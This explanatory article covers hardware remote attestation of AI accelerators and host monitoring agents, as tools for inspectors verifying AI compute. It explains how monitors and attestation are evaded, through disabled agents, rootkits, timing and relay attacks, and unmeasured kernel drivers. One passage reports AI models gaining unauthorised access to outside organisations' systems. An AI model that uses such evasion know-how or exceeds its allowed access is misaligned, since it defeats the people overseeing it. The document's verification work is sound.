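# Hardware-embedded monitoring and remote attestation of AI accelerators, compared with monitoring software

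## What is being checked, and against whom

In remote attestation, a machine gives a distant party signed evidence of its identity and state. Network operators can use this evidence to keep compromised devices off a network, and owners of confidential data can use it to check a server before sending data to it. Chip makers have extended remote attestation to AI accelerators, the processors (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) on which companies train and run large AI models. The main alternative is monitoring software on the servers themselves, which differs from attestation mainly in who could falsify the result.

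An inspector may want to confirm that a rack of accelerators in someone else's data centre runs approved firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device, and that nobody has altered the machines. Parts of this case already exist. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the chip designer Nvidia will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to deploy its tool Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia can then verify the hardware's identity and location during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers US export controls. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers a harder case, in which an inspector would need to know far more than where the chips are. Under the agreement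 it describes, the United States and China would have to declare in advance, and open to monitoring, any AI training run above a set quantity of computation.

### The parts of an AI server

An AI server contains several processors, and each runs firmware of its own. Four parts matter most to the inspector.

| Part | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Performs the calculations for training and running models, using its own memory | The chip vendor writes and signs the firmware; the operator chooses the version |
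| Host CPU | Runs the operating system and sends work to the accelerators | The operator, through the operating system and the firmware settings |
| Management controller | Switches the server on and off and updates firmware, even when the operating system is down | Whoever holds the operator's management credentials; the firmware usually comes from the server maker |
| Network card | Carries data between servers; some cards have general-purpose processors of their own | The operator; the firmware comes from the card's vendor |

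Control here covers two powers. A vendor can decide which firmware a part will accept by building the part to check the vendor's signature before running any code. The operator decides which accepted version to run and with what settings. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) also distinguishes the operator, who runs the hardware, from the tenant, whose software runs on it, and the user, who sends requests to that software remotely. A company that trains models in its own data centre is both operator and tenant.

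The accelerator, the management controller and the network card are separate parts, so approved firmware on the accelerator is not evidence about the other two. The inspector needs evidence on each part.

### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and if the function is sound, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. A measurement is a hash of firmware, software or configuration, recorded as evidence of what the machine loaded. The verifier compares it with a reference value, which is the measurement that an approved version should produce.

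A machine takes these measurements as it starts. Gloria Z gives the usual order for a CPU: permanent code in the chip's read-only memory runs first, then the firmware, the bootloader, the core of the operating system and, last, the application. In a measured boot each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and a protected register combines the results:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next stage))

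Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious program that loads late cannot remove the trace of what loaded before it.

The chain starts with the root of trust, which is the hardware and fixed code that the verifier has to assume are correct because nothing beneath them can check them. In the boot order described above, the root of trust includes the code in read-only memory.

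The inspector also needs to know that the measurements arrived unaltered, so the device adds a digital signature to its report using a private key called the attestation key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the report came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has changed it since. The manufacturer also fuses a secret key into the chip, which certifies the attestation key, and a chain of certificates connects both keys to the vendor's root certificate. Without this chain, as Gloria Z points out, the verifier knows only that some key signed the hash.

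A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data from the machine's own operating system and administrator. In a common design, the processor encrypts the area's memory with a key that no software can read. The hypervisor, the program that divides one machine into several virtual ones, still allots the memory but can read only ciphertext, though it can observe the pattern of memory accesses. Intel's SGX protects a single application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, regards Nvidia's H100 as the most relevant design for AI governance because its TEE is on the accelerator itself. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, describes newer accelerators that support an encrypted link ending inside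 the protected virtual machine, so the host operating system also cannot read data traveling between the CPU and the accelerator.

### One challenge and response

*RFC 9334*, an architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) announced in January 2023, provides the standard vocabulary for the exchange. The attester is the machine that produces evidence, the verifier checks that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches to the verifier for the device's ability to measure and sign correctly. A reference value provider, often the same company, gives the verifier the expected measurements. One organisation can hold several roles. In the example, each server is an attester, the inspector is the relying party, and the inspectorate would do well to run the verifier itself.

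A generic exchange goes as follows.

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a fresh random number, notes the time and sends the nonce to the server.
2. A protected part of the server, the attesting environment, collects measurements of the part under examination, the target environment.
3. The attesting environment puts the measurements and the nonce into one message, signs it with the attestation key and returns it.
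4. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificate chain up to a vendor key that it already holds, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values and issues an attestation result.
6. The relying party applies its own policy to the result. It might accept the server, restrict it, or send somebody to look.

The last step is easy to neglect, but the Trusted Computing Group warns that attestation has no effect on security if the results go into a log that nobody reads.

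The nonce prevents an operator from recording a good report and replaying it later. It proves less about the measurements inside the report. If the verifier sends the nonce at time *t*₁ and appraises the evidence at *t*₂, then *t*₂ − *t*₁ is an upper limit on the age of the signature. The firmware hash may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues therefore add the interval between the moment when the value arose and the moment of signing, and require that the sum stay below a threshold:

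(*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*signed − *t*value) < threshold

The verifier has to trust the attester for the age of a measurement, because only the attester has this information. A server that last measured its firmware at startup, thirty days ago, can still answer within two seconds, but its new signature covers a thirty-day-old measurement.

Even a fresh measurement leaves a check-to-use gap, the time between attestations in which somebody can change a machine and change it back. The literature review *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) lists the nonce as the usual countermeasure to attacks on this gap. A nonce protects against replayed answers but not against a change made just after an accurate answer, and Birkholz and colleagues accept that such a race is always possible.

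A rack of servers can be treated as a composite device, which Birkholz and colleagues illustrate with a large network router. Each slot in the router produces its own evidence, and a main slot, the lead attester, gathers it and passes it to the verifier with a description of the layout. In a rack, a dishonest lead attester could not rewrite evidence that each server had signed with its own key, but it could leave a server out, so the inspector needs an independent list of what should be in the rack.

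A matching hash means that the machine loaded an approved version of the firmware. It doesn't mean that the firmware is sound, and the approval is only as reliable as the audit behind it.

### Overlays, embedded monitors and tampering

Attestation checks what a machine has loaded. A monitor records what the machine does, such as how much computation it performs or how much data leaves it. A software overlay is monitoring software added to a host that was not designed to protect that software from the host's administrator. An embedded monitor is built into the chip, board or network hardware, and the host's software cannot rewrite it.

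Many real systems mix the two. The H100 has hardware counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, but Ansari notes that software reaches them through firmware interfaces meant for debugging, and rates the counters the weakest of three metering designs against a hostile operator. The Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many servers, has a related limit, since it stores and signs measurements but depends on other components to take them. Banks and colleagues use the term hybrid attestation for designs that combine a small piece of trusted hardware with ordinary software, mainly to save cost. When assessing any product, it therefore helps to know which step, from sensor to signed record, the host's administrator can still alter.

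Sales material tends to blur three terms for physical protection. A tamper-resistant device is hard to alter. A tamper-evident device shows a detectable trace if someone alters it. A tamper-responsive device acts when someone interferes with it, for example by erasing its keys. These properties are independent. A thin foil seal resists almost nothing but may still be good evidence of tampering. Some proposals combine the properties. One of these, the guarantee processor, is an auditable processor that would check an accelerator's use against agreed rules. It would sit inside an enclosure that erases its secrets when someone breaks in.

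### Three attackers

Whether any of this is adequate depends on who is trying to defeat it. Three attackers cover most of the ground.

The remote administrator has full rights on the host but no physical access. The designers of TEEs had mainly this attacker in mind, who may be a dishonest employee or an intruder with stolen credentials. The attacker may also be software already running on the cluster. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models had taken actions within its own network and that of the AI company Hugging Face. A remote administrator can switch off or rewrite a software overlay, but should not be able to alter code in read-only memory or read a key that the hardware keeps from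 all software, unless the design has a flaw.

The owner-operator is an attacker who can do everything the remote administrator can, and can also open the machine, with time, tools and spare parts to work on it. Banks and colleagues report that attestation protocols are commonly designed on the assumption that there is no physical attacker, because a protocol cannot defend against one. Their review concerns small connected devices, but the same assumption applies in data centres. Ansari, citing a RAND study, notes that the security features of current high-end GPUs are meant for clouds with many tenants and do not protect the GPU from physical attack.

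A state with a chip laboratory can open a chip and examine or modify its circuits. Ansari considers this realistic for single chips but economically implausible for thousands, and sees a greater danger in a compromised supply chain, where one hidden change at the design or manufacturing stage reaches a whole production run. Gloria Z explains that anyone who holds a chip's secret key, or who can certify a new one, can in principle sign valid reports for any measurement without possessing the chip. A state with influence over a vendor may therefore not need a laboratory.

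Ansari classifies attackers by resources, from commercial firms through well-funded non-state groups to states. Sorting them by access groups them differently, because even a modest company is an owner-operator if it owns its servers. Birkholz and colleagues describe grades of protection that roughly match the attackers. The minimum is isolation by the operating system, which a remote administrator can undo. The middle grade is a TEE, and the highest includes specialised hardware to protect the chip against physical attack.

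### One's own cluster and somebody else's

A company defending its own cluster and an inspector verifying another party's may use the same chips and protocol, but they face different threats. The company controls physical access, keeps the purchase records and decides which software to approve, and it worries mainly about remote administrators. The inspector suspects the party that physically holds the chips. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier can sensibly trust devices on its own premises while refusing identical devices that belong to others, because physical possession allows further attacks.

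That party also chooses what to present. Gloria Z sets three requirements: declarations of computing work must be accurate, the work must comply with the agreed policy, and the declarations must be complete. Attestation helps most with the first two. Completeness is harder to check. By an estimate in the same essay, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could divert 1 per cent of its capacity and reach 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. That is the strict threshold in a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk. A company defending its own cluster can count its machines, but an inspector has to work out how much undeclared computing there could be.

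Reference values are also a problem, because the inspected party may have written the software. The Trusted Computing Group concedes that if a state compels a cloud provider to install a compromised build, a hash alone is meaningless to the customer, and an independent party has to examine the software itself. Inspected states will resist giving that access. War on the Rocks argues that each added measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and even ordinary evidence carries this risk, because a list of firmware versions helps an attacker find the vulnerable ones.

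Gloria Z thinks most security flaws in TEEs can be fixed and sees the dependence on a few hardware vendors as the biggest open question. Ansari argues for a lower standard. Protection should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and ensure that a state attacking its own chips leaves evidence for others to find, much as nuclear inspectors rely more on detection than prevention. This argument is persuasive for a state with a chip laboratory, because no enclosure is likely to keep it out forever, but it assumes that inspectors will eventually be allowed to examine the hardware.

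## Monitoring software installed on the host

The cheapest way to monitor a server is to install a program on it, and operators of large clusters commonly do so for their own purposes. The program, called a host agent, runs in the background, takes readings and sends them to a central collector.

On an AI server, the agent's readings come from the accelerator's driver and the operating system. The driver, the software through which the operating system controls the chip, reports how busy the chip is, how much memory its programs occupy, how much power it draws, how hot it runs and how many hardware errors have occurred. The operating system lists the running processes and the accounts that started them. Its core, the kernel, can also notify the agent when, for instance, a program opens a file, loads a new driver or contacts another machine.

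Every few seconds or minutes, the agent timestamps a batch of readings and sends it over an encrypted connection. The collector checks the readings against rules and alerts staff if a chip overheats or an unfamiliar program starts. Products such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence gather readings from a fleet of accelerators. Installing an agent doesn't require opening a machine or buying a part, and an operator can put one on thousands of servers in a day with the tools that distribute its other software. The operator can also send out a new detection rule within hours of learning about a new kind of attack, whereas fixing a flaw in a monitor built into silicon may have to wait for the next generation of chips.

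### Equal privileges

A monitoring agent usually runs with administrator rights, and sometimes part of it runs inside the kernel. An attacker with remote administrator access has the same rights, so nothing on the machine reliably protects the agent. The attacker can stop the agent, block its messages, or alter the driver it reads from so that a chip in the middle of a training run appears idle. Signing the readings does not help, because they are already wrong when the agent signs them, and an administrator can also copy a signing key out of ordinary memory.

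It is also hard to tell why a server has stopped reporting. If a data centre has 10,000 servers and each is out of contact 0.1 per cent of the time because of restarts, failed parts and network trouble, about ten will be silent at any moment. An operator who wants to hide a few more can claim that those have failed too. Banks and colleagues report that most attestation protocols treat a device that does not answer as compromised, and they accept that this is inadequate where continuous operation matters, as in a hospital or a nuclear reactor. The rule suits a company that can send a technician to look, but an inspector who applied it to somebody else's data centre would make constant accusations, most of them false.

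Recent evidence that attackers disable monitoring comes mainly from ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. Companies defend against these attacks with endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, which are host agents specialised in security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques* (2026), the security company Halcyon found that shutting down these tools before encryption, once a specialist skill, had become standard practice among the leading groups by the second quarter of 2026. Apostol's *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats* reports a similar finding from Kaspersky. Both companies sell protection against such attacks. Halcyon also counted 1,988 attacks publicly claimed by 89 groups in that quarter, but neither article reports how often attackers disabled EDR tools.

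Some intruders avoid the agent instead. SANS, a security training organisation, warns that ransomware groups look for the machines with the weakest monitoring and work from there. An AI server also has weakly monitored parts of its own, because a host agent does not run on the management controller or the network card's processors.

These criminals start outside the victim's network and have to gain administrator rights before they can tamper with an agent, whereas an owner-operator already has those rights.

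### Moving the monitor into the hypervisor

A monitor can gain an advantage over an intruder by running beneath the operating system. When a server runs its work in virtual machines, a monitor in the hypervisor can read their memory from outside. An intruder with full rights inside a virtual machine cannot directly stop the monitor. The monitor can detect a rootkit by comparing the kernel's code with a reference value. A rootkit is malicious software that hides an intruder's presence, often by altering the information the kernel returns to other programs.

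A monitor in the hypervisor can read only the virtual machine's raw memory, so it has to reconstruct the list of processes from detailed knowledge of that version of the kernel. Operators also often give a virtual machine direct control of its accelerator for speed, and most commands to the chip then bypass the hypervisor. If an operator turns on a trusted execution environment such as Intel's TDX to protect a tenant's data, the monitor loses most of its visibility because it can then read only ciphertext.

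The monitor still depends on the hypervisor, a large program with flaws that an intruder can exploit to break out of a virtual machine and reach the monitor. It also depends on the hardware. *PowerAlert* (2017), which proposes checking a machine's integrity by measuring its power use, notes that checkers based on virtual machines are vulnerable to hardware-level attacks. The arrangement makes sense when a cloud provider monitors its tenants, because the provider administers the hypervisor. But when an inspector monitors the provider, the party under inspection administers the hypervisor, so it again has the same privileges as the monitor, this time at the hypervisor level. Proposals for guarantee processors avoid this problem by moving the monitor off the host's own processors.

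### Timing a checksum

In 2004 and 2005 Arvind Seshadri, Adrian Perrig and their colleagues proposed a way to check a machine that has no trusted layer. Their method, software-based attestation, needs no secret key or special hardware. The verifier sends a nonce, and a small program on the machine uses it to read memory in an unpredictable order and compute a checksum from the values. The verifier has a copy of the expected memory contents, so it can compute the expected checksum and compare it with the machine's.

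A correct checksum proves little by itself, because an attacker can keep a clean copy of the original code elsewhere in memory and redirect each read to the copy. Redirection takes extra instructions, however, and the attacker needs them on every read. The designers therefore make the program as fast as the processor allows, so that any added instruction lengthens the run, and the verifier measures how long the answer takes. It accepts a correct checksum only if

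measured time ≤ honest time + margin

where the margin allows for network delay and ordinary variation between runs.

In this invented example, an honest machine computes the checksum in 500 milliseconds (ms), cheating adds 1 per cent to that time, and the network adds a delay that varies between 0 and 10 ms.

| Situation | Honest time | Cheating time | Limit | Outcome for the cheater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
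| Verifier connected directly, margin 2 ms | 500 ms | 505 ms | 502 ms | Fails |
| Verifier across the network, margin 10 ms | 500 ms | 505 ms | 510 ms | Passes if the delay is 5 ms or less |
| Same network, checksum ten times as long | 5,000 ms | 5,050 ms | 5,010 ms | Fails |
| As above, on a processor 2 per cent faster than declared | 5,000 ms | 4,951 ms | 5,010 ms | Passes |

With a margin under 10 ms, the verifier across the network would sometimes reject uncompromised machines. A longer checksum solves this problem because a compromised machine's extra time grows with the number of reads, while the variation in network delay does not. It does not help against a faster processor, which speeds up every step in proportion.

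Seshadri and Perrig's group designed the first of these systems, SWATT, for small embedded devices. SWATT checks all of a device's memory, which takes too long on a large machine. *Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) adapted the method to a PC with an Intel Pentium processor. Pioneer's checksum covers only the checking program. Once the verifier has accepted the result, that program hashes whatever other software the verifier selects and then starts it, with interrupts turned off so that nothing else can run in between. The verifier can therefore set up a root of trust on a running machine and repeat the procedure at any time, whereas a measured boot records only what the machine loaded.

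Seshadri and colleagues also argued that software is easier to repair. Cryptographers had recently found a weakness in SHA-1, the hash function that Trusted Platform Modules then relied on, and owners could fix modules already in use only by replacing the hardware.

A short calculation gives the necessary length of the checksum. The number of rounds *n* has to satisfy

*n* > *c* × *a* / *o*

Here *c* is the processor's clock speed, *a* is the most time an attacker could save by using a network with no delay and loading the code into the processor's fast memory beforehand, and *o* is the number of extra clock cycles that cheating adds to each round. Seshadri and colleagues put *a* at 0.2516 ms and found that the fastest attack added 0.6 cycles per round. On a 2.8 GHz processor, this gives about 1.17 million rounds. They used 1.25 million, then doubled that to reduce false alarms, for a total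 running time of roughly 50 ms.

Seshadri and colleagues tested Pioneer for two hours from each of two places on a local network, alternating honest and cheating answers. Every cheating answer exceeded the time limit. At one place, the verifier also rejected 5 of 60 honest answers, which they attribute to a poor estimate of the network delay. A detector they built on Pioneer found every publicly known rootkit for the test machine's version of Linux.

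These results hold only if the verifier knows the exact processor, its clock speed and the speed of its memory, and the owner has not replaced or altered any hardware. The machine must also be unable to contact any other machine during the check, because a faster one could compute the answer on its behalf, which is a form of relay attack. Seshadri and colleagues therefore recommend Pioneer for networks under a single administration, such as a company's own cluster, where staff can set the network switches to isolate a machine. An inspector in somebody else's data centre does not control the switches or the processors.

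### Software attestation on a GPU

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU. Perrig was again among the designers. To keep network delay out of the timing, SAGE runs the verifier in the same server as the GPU, inside an enclave (a protected area) that Intel's SGX creates on the host CPU. A remote party first attests the enclave, which then times the GPU over an internal connection with a delay of about 500 nanoseconds. The check has five steps.

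1. The enclave loads the checking program onto the GPU and sends a separate random challenge to each of its 108 multiprocessors, the units that work in parallel.
2. Each multiprocessor computes a checksum over the program's code. The program occupies as many threads and registers as it can, so that an attacker has no spare capacity. Part of it also rewrites itself in every round according to the current checksum, which makes it costly to run an altered copy while checking a clean one.
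3. The GPU combines the partial checksums and returns the result, and the enclave checks both its value and the time it took.
4. The enclave and the GPU use the checksum as a short-lived secret while they agree on an encryption key.
5. The checking program hashes the user's program. If the hash is correct, the GPU runs the user's program directly, with no opportunity for the scheduler to insert another one first.

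In the main experiment, Ivanov and colleagues ran a simplified version of the check 100 times. It used 99 per cent of the GPU's peak capacity and took 494.1 ms on average. They set the time limit at 496.4 ms, which they estimated would reject about one in 200 runs of the unmodified code. When they added a single do-nothing instruction to the loop, the fastest run took 496.6 ms, 0.2 ms over the limit. The check delays the start of the user's program but does not slow it down afterwards. A large matrix multiplication took 215 million clock cycles with or without SAGE, though with SAGE it first had to wait for a check that took 757 million.

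The simplified version lacked the self-rewriting code. Adding that code required a much larger program, which used only 75 per cent of the GPU's capacity. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's extra instructions then affect the running time less, and they give no detection limit for this version. Another variant restored full use of the chip, but the Intel processor needed 39 minutes to compute the expected answer, which they consider impractical. The prototype can therefore expose a single added instruction or defend against altered copies, but nobody has shown it doing both. Ivanov and colleagues partly blame Nvidia's closed documentation, and they believe a chip maker could solve the problem, perhaps by providing one extra instruction.

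SAGE also depends on more trusted components than the term "software-only" implies. Its verifier runs in an SGX enclave, and remote attestation of that enclave relies on a secret embedded in hardware, although Ivanov and colleagues list independence from such secrets as an advantage because attackers have extracted them before. SAGE also requires trust in the GPU's driver and runtime library, which run outside the enclave on a host that the attacker is assumed to control. Ivanov and colleagues suggest moving the driver into the enclave but leave this to later work.

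### Attacks and replies

The most direct test of Pioneer's timing is Gardner, Garera and Rubin's *On the Difficulty of Validating Voting Machine Software with Software*. They wanted a poll worker with a clock to be able to verify a voting machine, so they made the checksum run long enough that cheating would add about three seconds. In the original results, cheating added about 1.23 per cent to the running time, so they expected a run of several minutes. On a newer Intel processor, cheating added only 0.16 per cent, and the run took 31 minutes.

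Gardner and colleagues suspect that newer processors execute more instructions in parallel, so the attacker's extra instructions add less time. If so, cheating could eventually add no time at all. An automatic verifier could still have detected the attack they built, and much sooner than a person could. A more serious problem is that the method works only if no faster program exists, and Seshadri and colleagues had admitted that they could not prove this for theirs. In a later presentation, several of Pioneer's designers reported that cheating added about 40 per cent to the running time on a different Intel processor. SAGE tries to counter parallel execution by keeping the whole chip busy, which the simplified version nearly achieved.

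Other attacks did not depend on small savings of time. In *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices*, Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) defeated SWATT and a related family of schemes on commercially available sensors. They also demonstrated two more general attacks, one that assembled a rootkit from fragments of legitimate code and another that compressed the legitimate code to make room for a malicious program. They argued that the weaknesses would be difficult to fix. A similar dispute arose over Genuity, an earlier system, when Shankar, Chew and Tygar attacked it successfully and its designers rejected their criticism.

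Seshadri and colleagues had already described a serious attack that Pioneer as built did not stop. A processor translates program addresses into physical locations in memory, and it stores recent translations separately for instructions and data. An attacker who makes the two sets differ can run altered code while the checksum reads a clean copy from the same program address. Seshadri and colleagues proposed either forcing the processor to discard its old translations or running the check in a special mode that does not use translation. Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi, in *Conqueror*, list this attack among Pioneer's limits and add that its design does not account for attackers who control a hypervisor.

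Sadeghi, Schulz and Wachsmann (2011) regard software attestation as generally vulnerable to attacks over the network and to collusion between devices. They propose adding a hardware circuit whose small physical irregularities give each chip its own responses. SAGE's designers reply that relaying a challenge to a GPU in another server adds network delay, which the verifier can detect if its timing margin is smaller than that delay. Their own experiment did not meet this condition, since its margin was about 2.3 ms and Seshadri and colleagues had measured delays of at most 0.25 ms on an ordinary local network in 2005. An identical GPU elsewhere in the building could therefore have answered in time.

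*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) continues the research on using timing to expose malicious software. The method works best when the machine that measures the time is directly connected to the device and the same party controls both. Banks and colleagues cite the SBAP scheme, which its designers used to check the firmware of an Apple keyboard. A company with older accelerators that cannot attest themselves is in a somewhat similar position and could get some benefit from the method. It suits an inspector poorly, because a large data centre contains thousands of identical, well-connected accelerators, any of which could respond in place of another.

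### Faults, misconfiguration and careless intruders

Most problems in a cluster do not involve anyone trying to deceive the monitor. Overheating chips, outdated drivers and disabled logs usually show up in ordinary reports. Host agents find such problems quickly and can identify the process or user involved, which is hard to do from power readings or network traffic counts.

Host agents also catch intruders who are careless or have not yet obtained full privileges. Arctic Wolf, a security company, reports that 5 per cent of the incidents it handled were attempted ransomware attacks that defenders contained before any encryption. Data from host agents helped to reveal the intruders as they explored the network and tried to gain further privileges. The figure doesn't measure how often agents succeed, because it excludes attacks that Arctic Wolf didn't handle, such as those a company's own staff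 stopped.

In these cases, it matters how quickly the agent sends its readings, because an intruder who takes over a server can disable the agent but cannot recall readings it has already sent. This protection requires the collector to be on a separate machine with separate credentials. If an agent suddenly stops reporting after an unusual login, the company can treat that as an alarm, because its staff can go to the server and check.

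## How an accelerator signs a report about itself

Readings from a host agent are only as trustworthy as the host's administrator. An accelerator can avoid this weakness by signing a report on its own firmware with a key that no software on the host can read. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have authenticated their firmware for several generations, and the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, added an on-chip root of trust and measured boot.

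Nvidia publishes only an outline of how these parts work together. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). They added logging code to the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver. For closed software, they replaced the libraries it calls with modified versions that recorded the calls. They then compared the records with Nvidia's patents and white papers. They could not observe the processors inside the GPU directly, so some of their account is inference.

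The test server had two AMD processors and eight H100s. One H100 was assigned to a confidential virtual machine, which the CPU's TEE protects from the host. The system did not yet support more than one GPU in this arrangement.

### From power-on to a running GPU

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into fuses on each GPU and issues a certificate for it. Nobody can change this device identity key afterwards.

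When the GPU powers on, several small processors inside it start one after another, and each runs only firmware that carries Nvidia's signature.

1. On some boards, a separate security chip made by Microchip starts first. It checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor, and that processor's permanent boot code checks the same firmware again.
2. The Foundation Security Processor checks the first part of the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU and receives commands from the host.
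3. This first part loads the rest of the System Processor's firmware into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it.
4. The GPU System Processor starts the Secure Processor, which verifies protected commands, erases memory and, according to Nvidia's patents, produces the attestation report.

Nvidia ships the System Processor's firmware with the driver, and the driver sends it to the GPU at each start. An administrator can replace the file only with another version that Nvidia has signed and not revoked, and the measurements record which version was loaded.

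For protected work, the operator also switches the GPU to confidential computing mode, which takes effect at the next reset. The GPU then blocks the host's access to most GPU memory and most control registers, the internal settings that an administrator could normally read and change. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the whole 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With the mode off, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error. With it on, only 0.02 per cent did, or 1,042 reads. Gu and colleagues could not tell whether the registers that remain readable are harmless, because Nvidia has not published what most registers do, and they ask Nvidia to explain them.

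### The attestation key and the exchange

The GPU does not sign reports with the key in its fuses. It mixes the fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. In outline:

attestation key = KDF(fused secret, H(firmware))

A key derivation function (KDF) always produces the same key from the same inputs, and the key does not reveal those inputs. The device identity key then signs a certificate for the public half of the attestation key.

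This lets an operator recover from some flaws. If an attacker steals the attestation key through a bug in one version of the measured firmware, the operator can install a corrected version, and the GPU will derive a different key. The stolen key cannot sign valid reports for the new version. The recovery fails if the attacker also obtained the fused secret.

The driver and the GPU communicate through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating the components of a computer. Nvidia (2025) lists the SPDM commands that its network devices accept, which let a host find out which version and features a device supports, agree on algorithms, fetch certificates, send a challenge and request measurements. On the H100, the driver and the System Processor also use SPDM to agree on a shared secret. They derive 44 keys from it, and 32 of these protect the channels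 that carry bulk data between the virtual machine and the GPU.

A check by a verifier running inside the confidential virtual machine goes as follows.

1. The verifier generates a nonce and collects five certificates. The GPU supplies those for the attestation key and the device identity key. The driver supplies the other three, which belong to the Nvidia authority that provisioned the chip, to the GPU model and to Nvidia's root.
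2. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
3. It checks the signatures along the chain and queries an Nvidia service to find out whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It requests the report. The GPU returns 64 measurement records, which hold hashes of firmware and settings, together with data that identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the startup firmware stored on the GPU's board. The attestation key signs the whole report.
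5. The verifier downloads two reference integrity manifests, one for that driver version and one for that VBIOS version. These are files of reference values that Nvidia has signed.
6. It compares each measurement with the permitted values. A single mismatch fails the GPU. If everything matches, the user can set the GPU to accept work.

Attestation can fail without tampering. Some Hopper GPUs failed after Nvidia's diagnostics had permanently switched off a faulty memory channel. The repair burned additional fuses, which changed the measurements, and older drivers did not recognise the new values as legitimate. Nvidia issued an advisory explaining that these failures were not security problems. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one wrong result can lead to the rejection of hardware worth millions, and that large machine-learning systems need almost all their components working.

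### What a passing result covers

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists every field in the result that a verifier produces. The table gives a simplified version.

| Field | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce matches | The GPU produced the report after the verifier sent its challenge | Whether anyone changes the GPU afterwards |
| Signature and certificates valid | A key that traces back to Nvidia signed the report, and Nvidia has not revoked it | Whether somebody has extracted the key |
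| Firmware identity matches certificate | The attestation key belongs to the firmware in the report | Whether that firmware is free of flaws |
| Hardware model and device identifier | Which type of GPU, and which individual chip, answered | Which server or building contains the chip |
| VBIOS version and measurements | The startup firmware and settings match Nvidia's reference values | What the firmware does, since outsiders cannot read its source code |
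| Driver version and measurements | The GPU firmware shipped with that driver matches Nvidia's reference values | Whether the driver on the CPU is genuine |
| Secure boot and debug status | Secure boot is on, and the GPU's debugging functions are off | What programs the GPU runs |

The report covers identity, firmware and configuration. It has no field for the model, the training data or the amount of computation. An H100 with approved firmware produces the same measurements whether it is training a new model, answering a chatbot's users or sitting idle.

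The row on the driver could be misread as covering the driver in the operating system's kernel. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a programmer reported that the GPU still passed attestation with a modified kernel driver loaded. A reply explained that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and that Nvidia's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. An operator could therefore alter the software that sends commands to the GPU without changing the GPU's report.

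### Adding the CPU's evidence

The CPU can supply part of what is missing. When a host starts a confidential virtual machine, an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV-SNP measures the machine's initial contents and can sign a report on them. If the measurements cover the Nvidia driver and the verifier, a remote party can use the CPU's report to check that software, then rely on the software to check the GPU.

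The measurements do not automatically extend that far. A virtual machine starts with a small amount of code in memory and loads the rest, including the driver, from a disk that the host controls. The programmer in the forum thread names two Linux features that can extend the measurements to the code loaded from disk. IMA hashes files as the system loads them, and dm-verity checks each block read from a disk against a tree of hashes. With dm-verity, the CPU's measurement has to cover only the hash at the top of the tree.

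Intel (2026) describes a service that combines the two kinds of evidence. A program on the server collects reports from the CPU and up to eight GPUs. Intel checks the CPU's report and forwards the GPU reports to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. Intel then returns one signed result with both verdicts. Intel also allows customers to attest the GPU alone, but warns that this is not a complete solution, because the GPU depends on the CPU's TEE to manage the data that enters and leaves it.

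Suppose an inspector has approved a virtual machine containing one program, which answers users' questions with a language model. The program stores the hash of a particular set of model weights (the numbers that training produces) and loads only weights that match it. The CPU's report then identifies the program, and the program's code restricts the virtual machine to that model. A company can achieve something similar by encrypting the weights. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026) recommends sending secrets such as the decryption key only to a virtual machine that has passed attestation.

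The method works less well for flexible software. If the approved image contains a general tool that runs whatever script a user sends over the network, the startup measurement is the same for a harmless script and a forbidden training run. Even a fixed program with a fixed model can serve many purposes, and neither report records what people ask it to do. An inspector who needs this information has to get the operator to accept a logging function in the approved program.

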